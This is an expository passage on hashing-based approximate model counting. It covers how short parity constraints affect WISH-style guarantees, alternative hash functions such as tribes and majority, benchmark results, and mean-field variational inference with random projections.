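On a problem with 1,000 variables, each parity constraint in WISH involves about 500 of them. SAT solvers slow down badly on formulas with many constraints this long, a problem that Agrawal, Bhavishya and Meel (2020) describe as widely known. In 2014 Ermon and his co-authors showed that somewhat shorter constraints keep WISH's guarantee, even without pairwise independence. Zhao and colleagues then worked out how short the constraints can get before that guarantee fails, and which weaker guarantees hold below that length.

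### Why long constraints are hard for solvers

A SAT solver chooses a value for one variable, works out which other values follow from it (propagation), and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. Much of its speed comes from propagation. A parity constraint on k variables contributes nothing to propagation until the solver has set k − 1 of them, so a short constraint can take effect early. A constraint on 500 variables has no effect until 499 of them have values, and by then the solver may have spent a long time in a region that the constraint rules out.

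Parity constraints on their own are easy to solve, because Gaussian elimination handles them as linear equations. They become hard when combined with the original formula. If there is no solution, the solver has to prove it, and its search amounts to a resolution proof, in which each step merges two clauses into a new one. The standard hard example is a family of formulas that Grigori Tseitin built from contradictory parity constraints in 1968. Adding up all the constraints exposes the contradiction at once, but a resolution proof can need exponentially many steps.

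A counter needs such proofs for its upper bound on the number of solutions, because the solver has to show for most draws of the random constraints that no solution satisfies them. For the lower bound, the solver only has to find a solution that satisfies the constraints.

### The 2014 result

In *Low-density Parity Constraints for Hashing-Based Discrete Integration*, Ermon, Gomes and colleagues (2014) took inspiration from error-correcting codes whose parity checks each involve only a few variables. They included each variable in a constraint with probability f, called the constraint's density, which could be lower than one half. With n variables, the average constraint length is n × f.

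Lower densities make it harder to separate configurations that are close together. If two configurations differ in w variables, a random constraint keeps them on the same side with probability

½ (1 + (1 − 2f)^w).

At f = ½, any two solutions have the same parity on a given constraint with probability one half, which gives pairwise independence. At lower densities the probability is above one half, and it is highest for near neighbours. With 1,000 variables and 500 constraints of average length 10, f is 0.01, and two solutions that differ in a single variable land in the same cell with probability 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent. With long constraints the probability would be 2^−500. Nearby solutions therefore tend to survive or disappear together.

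Ermon and colleagues observed that the counting argument works if the probability of two configurations landing in the same cell is low enough on average over the pairs in any sufficiently large set, even if it is too high for some pairs. They called hash functions with this property Average Universal. A configuration of n variables has only n neighbours at distance one, n(n − 1)/2 at distance two, and so on, so most pairs in a set of 2^100 solutions must be far apart. Short constraints separate distant pairs almost as well as long ones do.

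The result was a formula that gives a sufficient density, f*, from the number of variables, the number of constraints and the size of the set. For a 204-variable problem discussed later in this section, f* is 0.18, so about 37 variables per constraint are enough instead of 102. It was still unknown whether a lower density would also work, or how f* grows with the size of the problem.

### Shattering

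Zhao and colleagues studied these questions with a counting algorithm called SPARSE-COUNT, a version of WISH for problems in which every weight is 0 or 1. Starting at level i = 0, it draws i random parity constraints and uses a SAT solver to check whether any solution satisfies them all, then repeats this with fresh constraints. If such a solution exists in at least half of the draws, it moves on to level i + 1. Otherwise it stops and returns 2^(i−1).

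This procedure can err by continuing too long because small sets keep leaving survivors, or by stopping too early because a large set leaves none. Density does not affect the first error. The argument from WISH applies unchanged, because i constraints of any length keep a given solution with probability 1/2^i.

The second error does depend on density, and the paper's central definition, shattering, concerns this error. A family of hash functions shatters a set if a function drawn at random from the family leaves at least one member of the set in the chosen cell with probability at least ½ + ε, for a fixed positive ε. Zhao and colleagues proved that SPARSE-COUNT returns a constant-factor approximation with high probability if, for some fixed c of at least 2, the constraints at every level i shatter all sets of size 2^(i+c). With c = 2, the answer is then between one eighth and four times the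 true count.

They also proved a converse. If the constraints at level i fail to shatter some set of size 2^(i+c), SPARSE-COUNT will stop at that level or earlier at least half the time when it counts that set. It then returns at most 2^(i−1), which is too low by a factor of more than 2^c. Extra repetitions do not help, because the median of many draws converges on the wrong answer. Determining how long the constraints must be is therefore equivalent to determining which densities shatter every large set.

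### Why fewer than log n variables fail

Finding one set that a density does not shatter is enough to prove that the density is too low. Zhao and colleagues used a hypercube in which m + c variables are free and all the others are fixed at 0, where m is the number of constraints. This set has 2^(m+c) members.

Suppose a constraint happens to include none of the free variables. Its sum is then 0 for every member of the set, so it cannot split the set at all. If it requires an even sum, it keeps everything, and if it requires an odd sum, it removes everything. A single constraint of the second kind empties the cell. The chance that a given constraint does this is ½ (1 − f)^(m+c), so the chance that the cell contains anything is at most

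(1 − ½ (1 − f)^(m+c))^m.

With 1,000 variables, 500 constraints and c = 2, there are 502 free variables. If the constraints have an average length of 10, each one has a probability of 0.99^502, or 0.64 percent, of containing none of the free variables. About three of the 500 constraints will contain none, and each of those has an even chance of emptying the cell. The cell is therefore non-empty at most 20 percent of the time, although the set has four times as many members as there are cells. With an average length of 5, the chance of a non-empty cell falls to about one in a billion.

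The logarithm comes from the same calculation. The expected number of constraints that miss the free variables is roughly m × e^(−fm). This must not be much larger than 1, which gives a density f of about (ln m)/m. Zhao and colleagues proved that for any κ greater than 1 and large enough m, the density has to exceed (ln m)/(κm). When m is proportional to n, the average length n × f must therefore grow at least as fast as log n. They also note that the same threshold determines whether a random sparse table of zeros and ones has full rank. A constraint with no variables is a row of zeros, which lowers the rank and wastes the constraint.

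### Why log n variables are enough

The other direction has to cover every possible set, including the worst. The argument uses the variance of the number of survivors. Write μ for the average number of survivors, which is the size of the set divided by 2^m. Suppose one particular solution has survived, and let E be the largest number of other solutions that can be expected to survive with it. The variance is then at most

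μ (1 + E − μ).

With pairwise independence, E is almost equal to μ, so the variance is about μ. For μ = 4, the cell is then non-empty at least 80 percent of the time. Short constraints make E larger because near neighbours survive together, but if E is only slightly larger, the cell is still non-empty more than half of the time.

To bound E, Zhao and colleagues used the worst case from the 2014 paper. It assumes that the other solutions are packed as closely as possible around each solution, filling distance one completely, then distance two, and so on. No set can be packed this tightly around all its members at once, so the bound is pessimistic.

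They then split the other solutions into those closer than some fixed fraction of n and those farther away. At a density of k (ln m)/m, with k a large enough constant, the near group has a negligible effect on E. Each near solution is more likely than usual to survive, but there are very few of them compared with the number of cells. For the far group, the term (1 − 2f)^w is so small that a pair survives even 500 or 5,000 constraints with almost the same probability as under pairwise independence. The total is therefore close to what long constraints would give.

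The resulting theorem states that if m = αn, with α a fixed fraction between 0 and 1, then for large enough n a density of

(3.6 − 1.25 log₂ α) × (ln m)/m

is sufficient. Since the hypercube requires a density of at least about (ln m)/m, both bounds on the average length are of order log n. In this sense a length of order log n is both necessary and sufficient, while a standard constraint has a length proportional to n.

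For n = 1,000 and m = 500, (ln m)/m is 0.0124. The lower formula gives about 12 variables per constraint and the upper one about 60, compared with 500 for standard constraints. The theorem is asymptotic, and the paper does not state how large a problem must be for it to hold, so neither number is guaranteed at this size.

If we instead put the sizes directly into the formulas from the two proofs, the hypercube rules out average lengths below about 12. The variance formula gives a non-empty cell at least 53 percent of the time at length 30, 77 percent at length 40 and 80 percent at length 60, the same as for long constraints. So for this problem, the shortest length that works for every set is between about 12 and 30.

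Levels with fewer constraints need longer ones. If m grows only as a power of n smaller than 1, the sufficient density in the theorem is of order (log² m)/m, and if m stays constant, the density has to stay constant too. With 32 constraints, the worst-case hypercube has only 34 free variables out of 1,000, so a short constraint will often miss all of them. At this level the hypercube argument requires an average length of about 90, and the variance formula guarantees success only from about 320. These lengths are less of a burden than they seem, since the solver has only 32 constraints to handle. Short constraints suffice at the levels with m proportional to n, which Zhao and colleagues note are often the hardest to solve.

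They also point out that a SAT solver can handle constraints of logarithmic length as ordinary clauses. A parity constraint on k variables takes 2^(k−1) clauses, so if k is of order log n, the number of clauses is polynomial in n. The constants still matter, because a constraint on 12 variables takes 2,048 clauses and one on 30 takes more than 500 million. That is too many for any solver that needs the clauses written out, which CryptoMiniSat does not.

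### A lower bound at any length

Even constraints at density f* can produce formulas too hard for any current solver. Zhao and colleagues therefore derived bounds on the count that hold at every density, so a user can shorten the constraints until the solver can solve the formula and still get a valid result.

The lower bound uses the fact that the average number of survivors is |S|/2^m at any density, where |S| is the number of solutions. The chance that a cell is non-empty can never exceed the average number of solutions in it, so

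|S| ≥ 2^m × (probability that the cell is non-empty).

If 10 constraints leave a survivor 60 percent of the time, there are at least 1,024 × 0.6 ≈ 614 solutions. Earlier methods checked only whether survivors appeared at least half of the time, so the same observation would have given a lower bound of 2^8 = 256. The new bound also works when most cells are empty. For example, if 13 constraints leave a survivor 10 percent of the time, there are at least 819 solutions.

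The exact probability is unknown, so in practice the user estimates it from repeated draws. The user sets a threshold c and a safety margin κ, and draws T sets of constraints. If at least a fraction c of the cells are non-empty, then |S| is at least 2^m c/(1 + κ). This claim is wrong with probability at most exp(−κ²cT/((1 + κ)(2 + κ))). With 100 draws, a threshold of 0.6 and a margin of 0.5, the lower bound for the example is 409 instead of 614, with a failure probability of at most 1.8 percent. If the solver runs out of time on a cell, the user can safely count that cell as empty, since this can only lower the bound.

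Shorter constraints never make the lower bound invalid, but they can make it looser. When solutions survive in clumps, the average number of survivors stays the same, but most cells are empty and a few are crowded. A cell is then less likely to be non-empty, which lowers the bound. The bound loosens a lot for the hypercube but only a little for a set whose members are spread evenly.

### An upper bound, and what shorter constraints cost

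No useful upper bound for arbitrarily short constraints existed before this paper. If most cells are empty, one explanation is that the set is small, but another is that the constraints split it badly. Zhao and colleagues separated the two explanations with the variance formula. For given n, m and f, they computed the smallest size z at which the formula guarantees a non-empty cell at least three quarters of the time. They also proved that the guarantee only gets stronger as the set grows, so it covers every set larger than z. If at least half of the draws nevertheless give empty cells, the set is very unlikely to be larger than z. For 95 percent confidence this takes 72 draws. (The version in the conference proceedings prints the condition the wrong way round, while the longer version with the proofs has it right.)

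The abstract states that the bounds are valid for arbitrarily short constraints, and the introduction adds that they "gracefully degrade" as the constraints get shorter. The table illustrates this by applying the paper's formula to 1,000 variables and 500 constraints when most cells turn out to be empty.

| Average variables per constraint | Upper bound on the number of solutions |
|---|---|
| 500 | 3 × 2^500 |
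| 60 | 3 × 2^500 |
| 40 | 3.5 × 2^500 |
| 30 | 2^526 |
| 20 | 2^682 |
| 10 | 2^947 |

Shortening the constraints from 500 variables to 40 barely loosens the bound. Going from 40 to 30 loosens it by a factor of tens of millions, and at 10 variables it is not much better than 2^1000, the total number of configurations. The bound is still correct at every length, but it becomes uninformative over a fairly narrow range. This happens because it must hold even for the worst possible set, and short constraints work very badly on that set.

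Time-outs are also a bigger problem for upper bounds. A solver that runs out of time has not shown that the cell is empty, so the user has to count the cell as non-empty. If too few proofs of emptiness finish, the only upper bound is 2^n.

### Results on counting benchmarks

Zhao and colleagues tested the bounds on seven formulas from a standard collection. They used the solver CryptoMiniSat with Gaussian elimination switched on and tried densities from 0.01 to 0.5. The bounds also depend on the number of constraints m, so they first used a few draws to find a promising m and then collected more draws at that value. The baseline was the 2013 version of ApproxMC, which uses long constraints, with a 12-hour limit. All bounds hold with 95 percent confidence.

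The table converts the paper's natural logarithms to powers of ten. Instances whose names start with "lang" encode Langford's problem, a puzzle about spacing pairs of numbers in a row. The "ls8" instance is for counting 8 by 8 Latin squares, and "wff" marks random formulas.

| Formula | Variables | Lower bound (density) | True count | Upper bound (density) | ApproxMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lang12 | 576 | 10^4.9 (0.1) | about 10^5 | 10^6.5 (0.5) | 10^5.3 |
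| wff.3.150.525 | 150 | 10^13.8 (0.1) | 10^14.1 | 10^15.2 (0.5) | 10^14.1 |
| 2bitmax-6 | 252 | 10^29.2 (0.5) | 10^29.3 | 10^30.3 (0.5) | time-out |
| wff.3.100.150 | 100 | 10^21.0 (0.5) | 10^21.3 | 10^22.1 (0.5) | time-out |
| ls8-normalized | 301 | 10^11.0 (0.02) | 10^11.7 | 10^87.5 (0.02) | time-out |
| lang15 | 1,024 | 10^8.5 (0.02) | not given | 10^153 (0.02) | time-out |
| wff.4.100.500 | 100 | 10^16.5 (0.05) | not given | 10^30.1 (0.05) | time-out |

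The lower bounds are good even at low densities. For the Latin squares, constraints with an average of six variables gave a bound within a factor of about five of the true count. On lang12, the lower bound took 1,280 seconds to compute, while ApproxMC took 47,042. Zhao and colleagues found that the lower bound on lang12 was not very sensitive to density and that the other formulas showed a similar pattern.

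The four upper bounds that came within a factor of about 30 of the true count all used the standard long constraints, with a density of 0.5. The three that used short constraints are very loose. For wff.4.100.500 the bound is 2^100, the number of all configurations, so it carries no information. For the Latin squares it is 10^87.5, compared with 10^90.6 configurations. Zhao and colleagues correctly emphasise that short constraints gave a non-trivial upper bound on lang12 in 0.1 percent of the computing time that long constraints need, but a non-trivial bound can still be many orders of magnitude too high.

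The speed advantage over ApproxMC also has more than one cause. On lang12, the upper bound took 19,000 seconds even with long constraints, less than half of ApproxMC's time, partly because the new method needs only one solution per draw, whereas ApproxMC searches for tens or hundreds. But ApproxMC lets the user choose the accuracy in advance. The first measured speed-up from short constraints in an approximate counter that keeps such a guarantee came later, according to *Sparse Hashing for Scalable Approximate Model Counting* (Meel and Akshay, 2020).

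### Counting tables of data

The second application came from statistics. A contingency table shows how often each combination of two characteristics occurs, for example how many men and women in a sample are left-handed or right-handed. Fisher's exact test measures how surprising the entries would be if the characteristics were unrelated, by comparing the observed table with all others that have the same row and column totals. If a 2 by 2 table has two people in every row and every column, the top left entry can be 0, 1 or 2, and it determines the rest, so there are three possible tables. The number of possible tables grows rapidly with table size, so for larger tables statisticians usually use approximate tests such as the chi-squared test.

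Counting these tables is #P-complete even when there are only two rows. Some problems also have structural zeros, entries that must be 0 because the combination is impossible. If every row and column total is 1, each table assigns drivers to buses, as in the depot example, and a structural zero marks a bus that a driver cannot handle. Zhao and colleagues used Valiant's result on the permanent to show that counting tables with structural zeros is also #P-complete.

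They wrote each entry as a string of bits, added the row and column totals as arithmetic constraints, and drew the random parity constraints over the individual bits. They then used Z3, Microsoft's SMT solver, to search for tables that met all the conditions. They found that integer programming solvers did not scale well on this problem, because those solvers are built to optimise and not just to find a feasible solution. *Approximate Counting in SMT and Value Estimation for Probabilistic Programs* (Chistikov, Dimitrova and Majumdar, 2014) had already combined hashing with an unmodified Z3 to count the solutions of formulas with integer arithmetic, with a guarantee of any chosen accuracy. It also explained that random sampling works well for common events, but that hashing is better suited to very rare ones, because sampling needs about 1/p samples to estimate a probability p.

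Zhao and colleagues tested six sets of totals with a time limit of ten minutes. The table gives the results as powers of two. The f* column gives the density that the 2014 formula requires for a constant-factor guarantee.

| Data | Size | f* | Lower bound (density) | True count | Upper bound | All configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin's finches by island | 12 × 17 | 0.18 | 2^53 (0.03) | 2^55.9 | 2^150 | 2^204 |
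| Perceptions of climate change | 9 × 6 | 0.19 | 2^58 (0.04) | unknown | 2^183 | 2^236 |
| Marriages among the Purum of India | 5 × 5 | 0.26 | 2^29 (0.13) | unknown | 2^52 | 2^125 |
| Defects by machine | 4 × 7 | 0.34 | 2^15 (0.10) | unknown | 2^17 | 2^76 |
| Synthetic | 8 × 8 | 0.41 | 2^5 (0.30) | 50 | 2^16 | 2^64 |
| Synthetic | 20 × 20 | 0.42 | 2^8 (0.40) | 362 | 2^14 | 2^400 |

The finch data record which of 12 species live at which of 17 locations in the Galápagos. The lower bound of 2^53 is within a factor of about 7.5 of the true count, although the constraints involved an average of only six of the 204 variables, where f* would require 37. The upper bound is 2^94 times too high. The bounds are closest for the machine defects, where the count is between 2^15 and 2^17 if both bounds hold. The authors compared the upper bounds with the number of configurations, and every bound is far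 below it, but only the one for machine defects would be precise enough for most purposes.

The paper also does not compute p-values for Fisher's test. It reports plain counts of tables, whereas a p-value is a ratio of weighted sums over tables, because the test does not treat all tables of whole numbers as equally likely. The wider gap between the bounds would matter even more for a ratio, since errors in the two sums can compound.

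### Choosing which variables to include

The log n theorem assumes that the constraints must work for every possible set and that each variable is equally likely to appear in them. *Adaptive Hashing for Model Counting*, a later paper from the same group by Kuck, Dao and colleagues, drops both assumptions. They note that for the hard formulas they studied, lower bounds from existing methods are usually hundreds of orders of magnitude too low. The hypercube suggests a remedy, since constraints on it fail when they include only variables that have the same value in every solution. These frozen variables are useless for splitting the set, and variables that almost always have the same value are nearly as bad.

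Their algorithm uses the solutions that the solver finds along the way, which earlier methods discarded, to learn which variables are frozen. These solutions are roughly a uniform sample of the whole set, so they show how often each variable is 1. The algorithm assigns variables to the constraints in turn, starting with those closest to being 1 in half of the solutions, so that every constraint gets some useful ones. The constraints build on a design by Dimitris Achlioptas and Panos Theodoropoulos, in which all constraints have the same length and all variables appear equally often.

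Kuck and colleagues also reduced the variance directly by drawing several independent sets of constraints and averaging the numbers of solutions found. This takes more solver calls, but they can run in parallel. A misleading sample loosens the lower bound but doesn't invalidate it, because the proof only needs the required parities to be random.

Across 1,198 formulas, the two changes together raised the lower bound by a median factor of 2^13, or about 8,200. That is just under four orders of magnitude, so it closes only a small part of the gap on formulas where the old bounds were too low by hundreds of orders of magnitude. On one formula chosen for its difficulty, very short constraints with the new method gave a much tighter bound than constraints 1.5 times as dense with the older design, and did so more than 100 times faster when spread over ten processor cores.

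## Hash functions other than parity constraints

Shorter parity constraints are easier for solvers. In *Beyond Parity Constraints*, Achim, Sabharwal and Ermon (2016) looked instead for other random rules that are easier for solvers and still split the configurations well enough for counting. They proposed two, which give valid lower bounds on a count but no useful upper bounds.

All such rules are built the same way from a yes-or-no function f with a few inputs. Each input is a randomly chosen variable of the problem, and a separate coin toss decides whether to negate it. The rule keeps only the configurations for which f outputs "yes". In a parity constraint, f outputs "yes" when an odd number of its inputs are 1.

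### Writing a function as a sum of parities

The quality of a rule depends on the Fourier expansion of f, which expresses f as a weighted sum of parity functions. A small example is AND, which outputs "yes" only if both inputs are 1. In the table, −1 means "yes" and +1 means "no". Each parity column contains −1 if an odd number of the listed inputs are 1, and +1 otherwise.

| x1 x2 | Parity of x1 | Parity of x2 | Parity of both | AND |
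|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 0 1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 1 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 1 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The coefficient of a parity is the average, over all rows, of its column multiplied by the function's column. For the parity of both inputs this is (1 − 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = −½. The constant function, which is +1 in every row, also counts as a parity (of no inputs), and its coefficient is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = ½. The full expansion is

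AND = ½ + ½ (parity of x1) + ½ (parity of x2) − ½ (parity of both).

The set of coefficients is the function's Fourier spectrum. Their squares always add up to 1, and here each of the four squares is 1/4. XOR, which outputs "yes" if exactly one input is 1, is identical to the last parity column, so its coefficient for that parity is 1 and the others are 0.

### From the spectrum to the cells

Suppose two configurations differ in a fraction d of the variables. The product of their two outputs is +1 if the outputs agree and −1 if they differ. Replacing both outputs with their expansions gives one term for every pair of parities. The random negations make the terms with two different parities average to zero. In the remaining terms, each input contributes +1 if the configurations agree on its variable and −1 if they differ, which averages 1 − 2d. The probability that the outputs agree is therefore

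½ (1 + Σ c² (1 − 2d)^s),

where the sum runs over all parities, c is the coefficient of a parity and s is the number of inputs it involves. Wei and Ermon (2017), in *General Bounds on Satisfiability Thresholds for Random CSPs via Fourier Analysis*, prove a general version of this formula. With several independent constraints, two configurations share a cell if their outputs agree on every one, so the probabilities multiply.

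For two configurations that differ in a tenth of the variables, the formula gives 0.905 for AND and 0.82 for XOR. If they differ in half the variables, it gives 0.5 for XOR but 0.625 for AND, because AND outputs "no" three times out of four.

Choosing f amounts to dividing a total weight of 1 among the parities. For any d between 0 and ½, the factor (1 − 2d)^s shrinks as s grows, so the best choice puts all the weight on the parity of all the inputs. Ermon states the same result in his talk slides, *Probabilistic Inference and Accuracy Guarantees*, in terms of noise sensitivity, the chance that f's output changes when each input flips with a small probability. He writes that more noise-sensitive functions make better hash functions, and he calls XORs "the 'best' hash function".

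*The Relative Exponential Time Complexity of Approximate Counting Satisfying Assignments* (2012) had already applied Fourier analysis to approximate counting, connecting the Fourier coefficients of a distribution to the behaviour of hash functions made of short parities. Achim and colleagues instead analysed the spectrum of the hash function itself, which let them compare parity constraints with any other kind of rule.

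### Tribes and majority

No rule with the same number of inputs can beat parity on these statistics, so a replacement has to make up for its weaker splitting by being easier to solve. Achim and his co-authors told the reviewers for ICML, the machine learning conference that published the paper, that they had chosen two functions by weighing tractability against the spectrum. Complexity theorists had already worked out the spectra of both.

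The tribes function comes from a model of voting, in which a proposal passes if at least one tribe votes for it unanimously. Achim and colleagues used it for model counting. Ermon's slides give an example with seven inputs:

(x1 and x2 and not x3) or (not x4 and not x5) or (not x6 and x7).

The tribes constraint is easy to write for a SAT solver. One extra variable per tribe records that the tribe is unanimous, seven clauses of two literals tie these variables to the inputs, and one clause requires at least one unanimous tribe. A parity constraint on seven variables needs 64 clauses of seven literals each. The tribes constraint also propagates after fewer assignments. Setting x1 to 0 and x4 to 1 prevents the first two tribes from being unanimous, which forces x6 to be 0 and x7 to be 1. The parity constraint forces a value only after the other six are set.

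The majority function equals 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Achim and colleagues used it for weighted sums in a modified version of WISH. For an integer programming solver, a majority constraint on seven variables is a single inequality, x1 + … + x7 ≥ 4, with 1 − x in place of x wherever the coin toss negates an input. Setting every variable to one half satisfies the parity constraints but violates this inequality, because the sum is only 3.5. A majority constraint can therefore tighten the solver's upper bound before any splitting.

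The table shows the statistical drawback by giving the probability, for the tribes example above, that two configurations get the same result from one constraint on seven variables.

| Share of variables that differ | Parity | Majority | Tribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.934 | 0.979 | 0.983 |
| 10% | 0.605 | 0.832 | 0.846 |
| 30% | 0.501 | 0.642 | 0.630 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Small differences matter because the probabilities multiply across constraints. Compared with pairwise independence, two configurations that differ in 30 percent of the variables share a cell only 9 percent more often under 50 parity constraints, but about 260,000 times more often under 50 majority constraints.

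### Lower bounds without upper bounds

A lower bound on a count requires only the exact probability that each configuration survives a constraint. A majority constraint with an odd number of inputs keeps each configuration with probability ½, so the half of the WISH argument that bounds the medians from above still holds. The tribes example keeps 65 of its 128 input patterns, so a hundred such constraints reduce a set by a factor of about 2^97.8 on average. Assuming 2^100 would overstate the lower bound by a factor of nearly five.

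An upper bound requires a guarantee that at least one element of a large set will almost always satisfy the hash constraints, and neither function provides this guarantee. An ICML reviewer wrote that their statistical properties support good lower bounds but are too weak for upper bounds, and called this a pity because upper bounds are the hard part.

Majority and tribes constraints can fail badly on the hypercube where short parity constraints also fail. It has 502 free variables out of 1,000, and 500 constraints are applied to it. A majority constraint on seven variables removes the whole set if at least four of its inputs are fixed variables with the wrong value, which happens about 7 percent of the time. The chance that anything survives all 500 constraints is therefore at most 2 in 10^16. That chance is below 1 in 10^25 for the tribes example and at most 15 percent for parity constraints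 of the same length. A counter that took an empty cell as evidence of a small set would be wrong here almost every time.

Making the constraints longer solves this problem for parity but helps only a little for majority. If two configurations differ in a tenth of the variables, the probability that they get the same answer falls towards 0.5 as a parity constraint grows, but it never falls below 0.795 for majority. The theorem "Majority is Stablest", which *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) explains, shows that majority is close to the worst choice by this measure. Its noise sensitivity (the probability that the answers differ) is close to the lowest possible among functions that answer "yes" half of the time and depend strongly on no single input.

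Wei and Ermon's work on random constraints shows the same weakness in another way. If the set being counted contains all 2^n configurations, an ideal hash function should let some configurations survive until there are about n constraints. Long parity constraints come close to this limit. For long majority constraints, Wei and Ermon could prove only that some configurations survive with constant probability up to about 0.11n constraints. The true limit is between that and n. They trace the gap to majority's large coefficients on single inputs, which make neighbouring configurations survive or disappear together.

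### The benchmarks

Achim and colleagues tested tribes constraints on formulas with up to 8,700 variables and 170,000 clauses. Ermon's slides report results for eight instances without giving units. The times are probably in seconds, and the counts are evidently exponents of ten. The slides list true values of 24 and 33 for Latin squares of order 10 and 11, and there are 7.6 × 10^24 and 5.4 × 10^33 such squares if the first row and column are in a fixed order.

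| Formula | True count | Tribes bound | Parity bound | Tribes time | Parity time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LS10 | 10^24 | 10^18 | 10^19 | 1 | 209 |
| LS11 | 10^33 | 10^25 | 10^24 | 28 | 623 |
| LS12 | not given | 10^32 | 10^29 | 34 | 658 |
| LS13 | not given | 10^33 | 10^34 | 3 | 74 |
| LS14 | not given | 10^36 | 10^34 | 12 | 761 |
| LS15 | not given | 10^39 | 10^34 | 51 | 829 |
| 20RDR45 | not given | 10^29 | 10^29 | 1 | 523 |
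| 23RDR45 | not given | 10^27 | 10^10 | 7 | 800 |

Tribes constraints were faster than parity constraints on every formula, by factors of 16 to 523. They gave the larger lower bound on five formulas and tied on one. Parity constraints gave a bound about ten times larger on LS10 and LS13.

The bounds are loose. For LS11, the better of the two is more than eight orders of magnitude too low, and the gap grows with the size of the square. Published estimates put the number of Latin squares of order 15, counted in the same way, near 10^86, 47 orders of magnitude above the tribes bound. Some of the advantage over parity may reflect a weak baseline. The name 23RDR45 appears to refer to the colouring problem with 23 points on which MBound had already reached about 10^19 with parity constraints. Compared with that figure, the tribes constraints gained eight orders of magnitude rather than seventeen.

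The evidence for majority constraints is thinner. The synthetic test estimated the partition function of a graphical model at different coupling strengths. In the submitted version, mean field appeared to beat the new method at coupling strengths below 1.5, and a reviewer asked why. According to the reply, the code had added up only some of the levels in the WISH sum, which made the total too small and the new method look worse than it was. The reply also reported that, after the correction, majority constraints gave better results than mean field at every coupling strength. Both methods produce lower bounds, so the comparison shows which bound is higher but not how close either is to the true value.

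### Why later counters kept parity constraints

No prominent approximate counter seems to have adopted either function. *The Rise of Approximate Model Counting*, a later overview of the field, lists the main works on hashing-based counting from 1983 to 2020. The list includes the paper by Zhao and colleagues on short parity constraints but does not seem to include *Beyond Parity Constraints*. Ermon and Sabharwal returned to parity constraints in later work on adaptive hashing with Kuck and colleagues.

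The literature contains no direct argument against tribes or majority constraints, but it offers some likely reasons for their neglect. One is that they give no upper bound on the number of solutions. Counters in the ApproxMC family count the solutions in one randomly chosen cell and multiply by the number of cells. The result is reliable as both an upper and a lower bound only if the cells are roughly equal in size, which the proofs establish through independence. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (2024), for example, proves that random parity constraints treat any three different configurations independently. Tribes and majority constraints do not do this even for two.

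Improvements in solvers also favoured parity constraints. CryptoMiniSat does not need the 64 clauses in the comparison above, and it can combine parity constraints by Gaussian elimination, which does not work for tribes or majority constraints. The sparser parity constraints that Meel and Akshay tested on 1,893 benchmarks further reduced the need for an alternative.

Later researchers applied Fourier analysis to the set being counted instead. *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (2026) gives an exact formula for the variance in the number of solutions that survive a random set of parity constraints. The variance is a sum of squared Fourier coefficients of the solution set, and each coefficient measures how unevenly one parity splits the solutions. The paper also describes "matched" hash functions, which use a few known solutions to avoid any combination of constraints that would fail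 to separate those solutions.

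## Variational inference with random projections

The main limit on WISH is the time its solver takes. Hsu and colleagues kept the random constraints but replaced the solver with mean field, which is fast but can give a lower bound on Z that is too low by an arbitrarily large factor. With the constraints, the bound is provably within a factor proportional to the number of variables, provided the program finds the best possible solution to every constrained problem, which theirs cannot guarantee.

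### The closest simple distribution

Variational methods look for the member q of a simple family that is closest to the model's distribution p. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log (q(x)/p(x)),

where the sum runs over all configurations x. It is zero if q and p are identical and positive otherwise. The member of the family with the smallest divergence is called the information projection, or I-projection, of p onto the family.

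A program cannot compute this divergence directly, because p(x) is the weight w(x) divided by Z, and Z is unknown. Substituting w(x)/Z for p(x) and rearranging gives

log Z = H(q) + Σ q(x) log w(x) + KL(q‖p),

where H(q) = −Σ q(x) log q(x) is the entropy of q, a measure of how widely q spreads its probability. The left side does not depend on q. Raising the first two terms on the right therefore lowers the divergence by the same amount, and a program can do that without knowing Z. Since the divergence is never negative, those two terms are also a lower bound on log Z, and the error of the bound is exactly the divergence that remains. In the road scene, mean field gave 52.7 where the truth is 60, so the remaining divergence is log(60/52.7), or 0.13.

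The size of the remaining divergence depends on the model. Jain, Koehler and Mossel (2018) studied this for Ising models in *The Mean-Field Approximation*. For n spins with equally strong interactions, the error per spin shrinks to zero as n grows if the number of interacting pairs grows faster than n log n. Mean field is therefore very accurate when every spin interacts with every other. It is known to be inaccurate on sparse structures such as trees, and a square grid is also sparse, with only about two pairs per spin.

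### A distribution with two peaks

The KL divergence is infinite if q gives any probability to a configuration that p rules out, but it grows only modestly if q gives no probability to a likely one. Take two yes-or-no variables with weight 1 if they agree and 0 if they differ. Then p has two equal peaks, 00 and 11, and Z = 2. If either variable is uncertain under an independent q, then q gives some probability to 01 or 10, which p rules out, so q must put all its probability on one peak. Its entropy and average log weight are then both 0, and the bound is Z ≥ 1, half the true value.

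With fifty such pairs, or 100 variables, there are 2^50 equal peaks, and the best independent q still puts all its probability on one of them. The bound remains 1, while Z is about 10^15. The error grows without limit as the number of pairs increases.

Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025), in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, proved a general version for continuous variables. If two peaks lie on opposite sides of a dividing line in at least two coordinates, the best mean-field distribution puts all its probability on one of them. This adds −log s to the error, where s is that peak's share of the probability. For two equal peaks that is only a factor of 2 in Z, but the marginal probabilities can be far worse. If the peaks hold 51 and 49 percent and each is itself an independent distribution, the optimum ignores the smaller peak, so an event that always happens there and never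 in the larger one gets probability 0 instead of 0.49. Better optimisation does not help, because the result describes the optimum. When the peaks overlap slightly, a little probability can remain on the smaller one, and Sheng and colleagues bound how much.

They also tested a remedy that rotates the coordinates before applying mean field, but it covers only two peaks. A richer family does not always help either. *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* (2024) analysed mixtures of bell curves and found that the optimisation can lose peaks even when the family can represent all of them.

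### Constraining the model before projecting it

Hsu and colleagues first simplify the model by drawing m random parity constraints, as in WISH, and keeping only the configurations that satisfy them. The sum of their weights, Z(A,b), averages Z/2^m over the random draws, so 2^m × Z(A,b) is an unbiased estimate of Z. The variance of this estimate, divided by Z², is (2^m − 1) Σ p(x)². For a distribution spread evenly over K configurations, Σ p(x)² is 1/K, so the estimate is reliable as long as 2^m is well below K.

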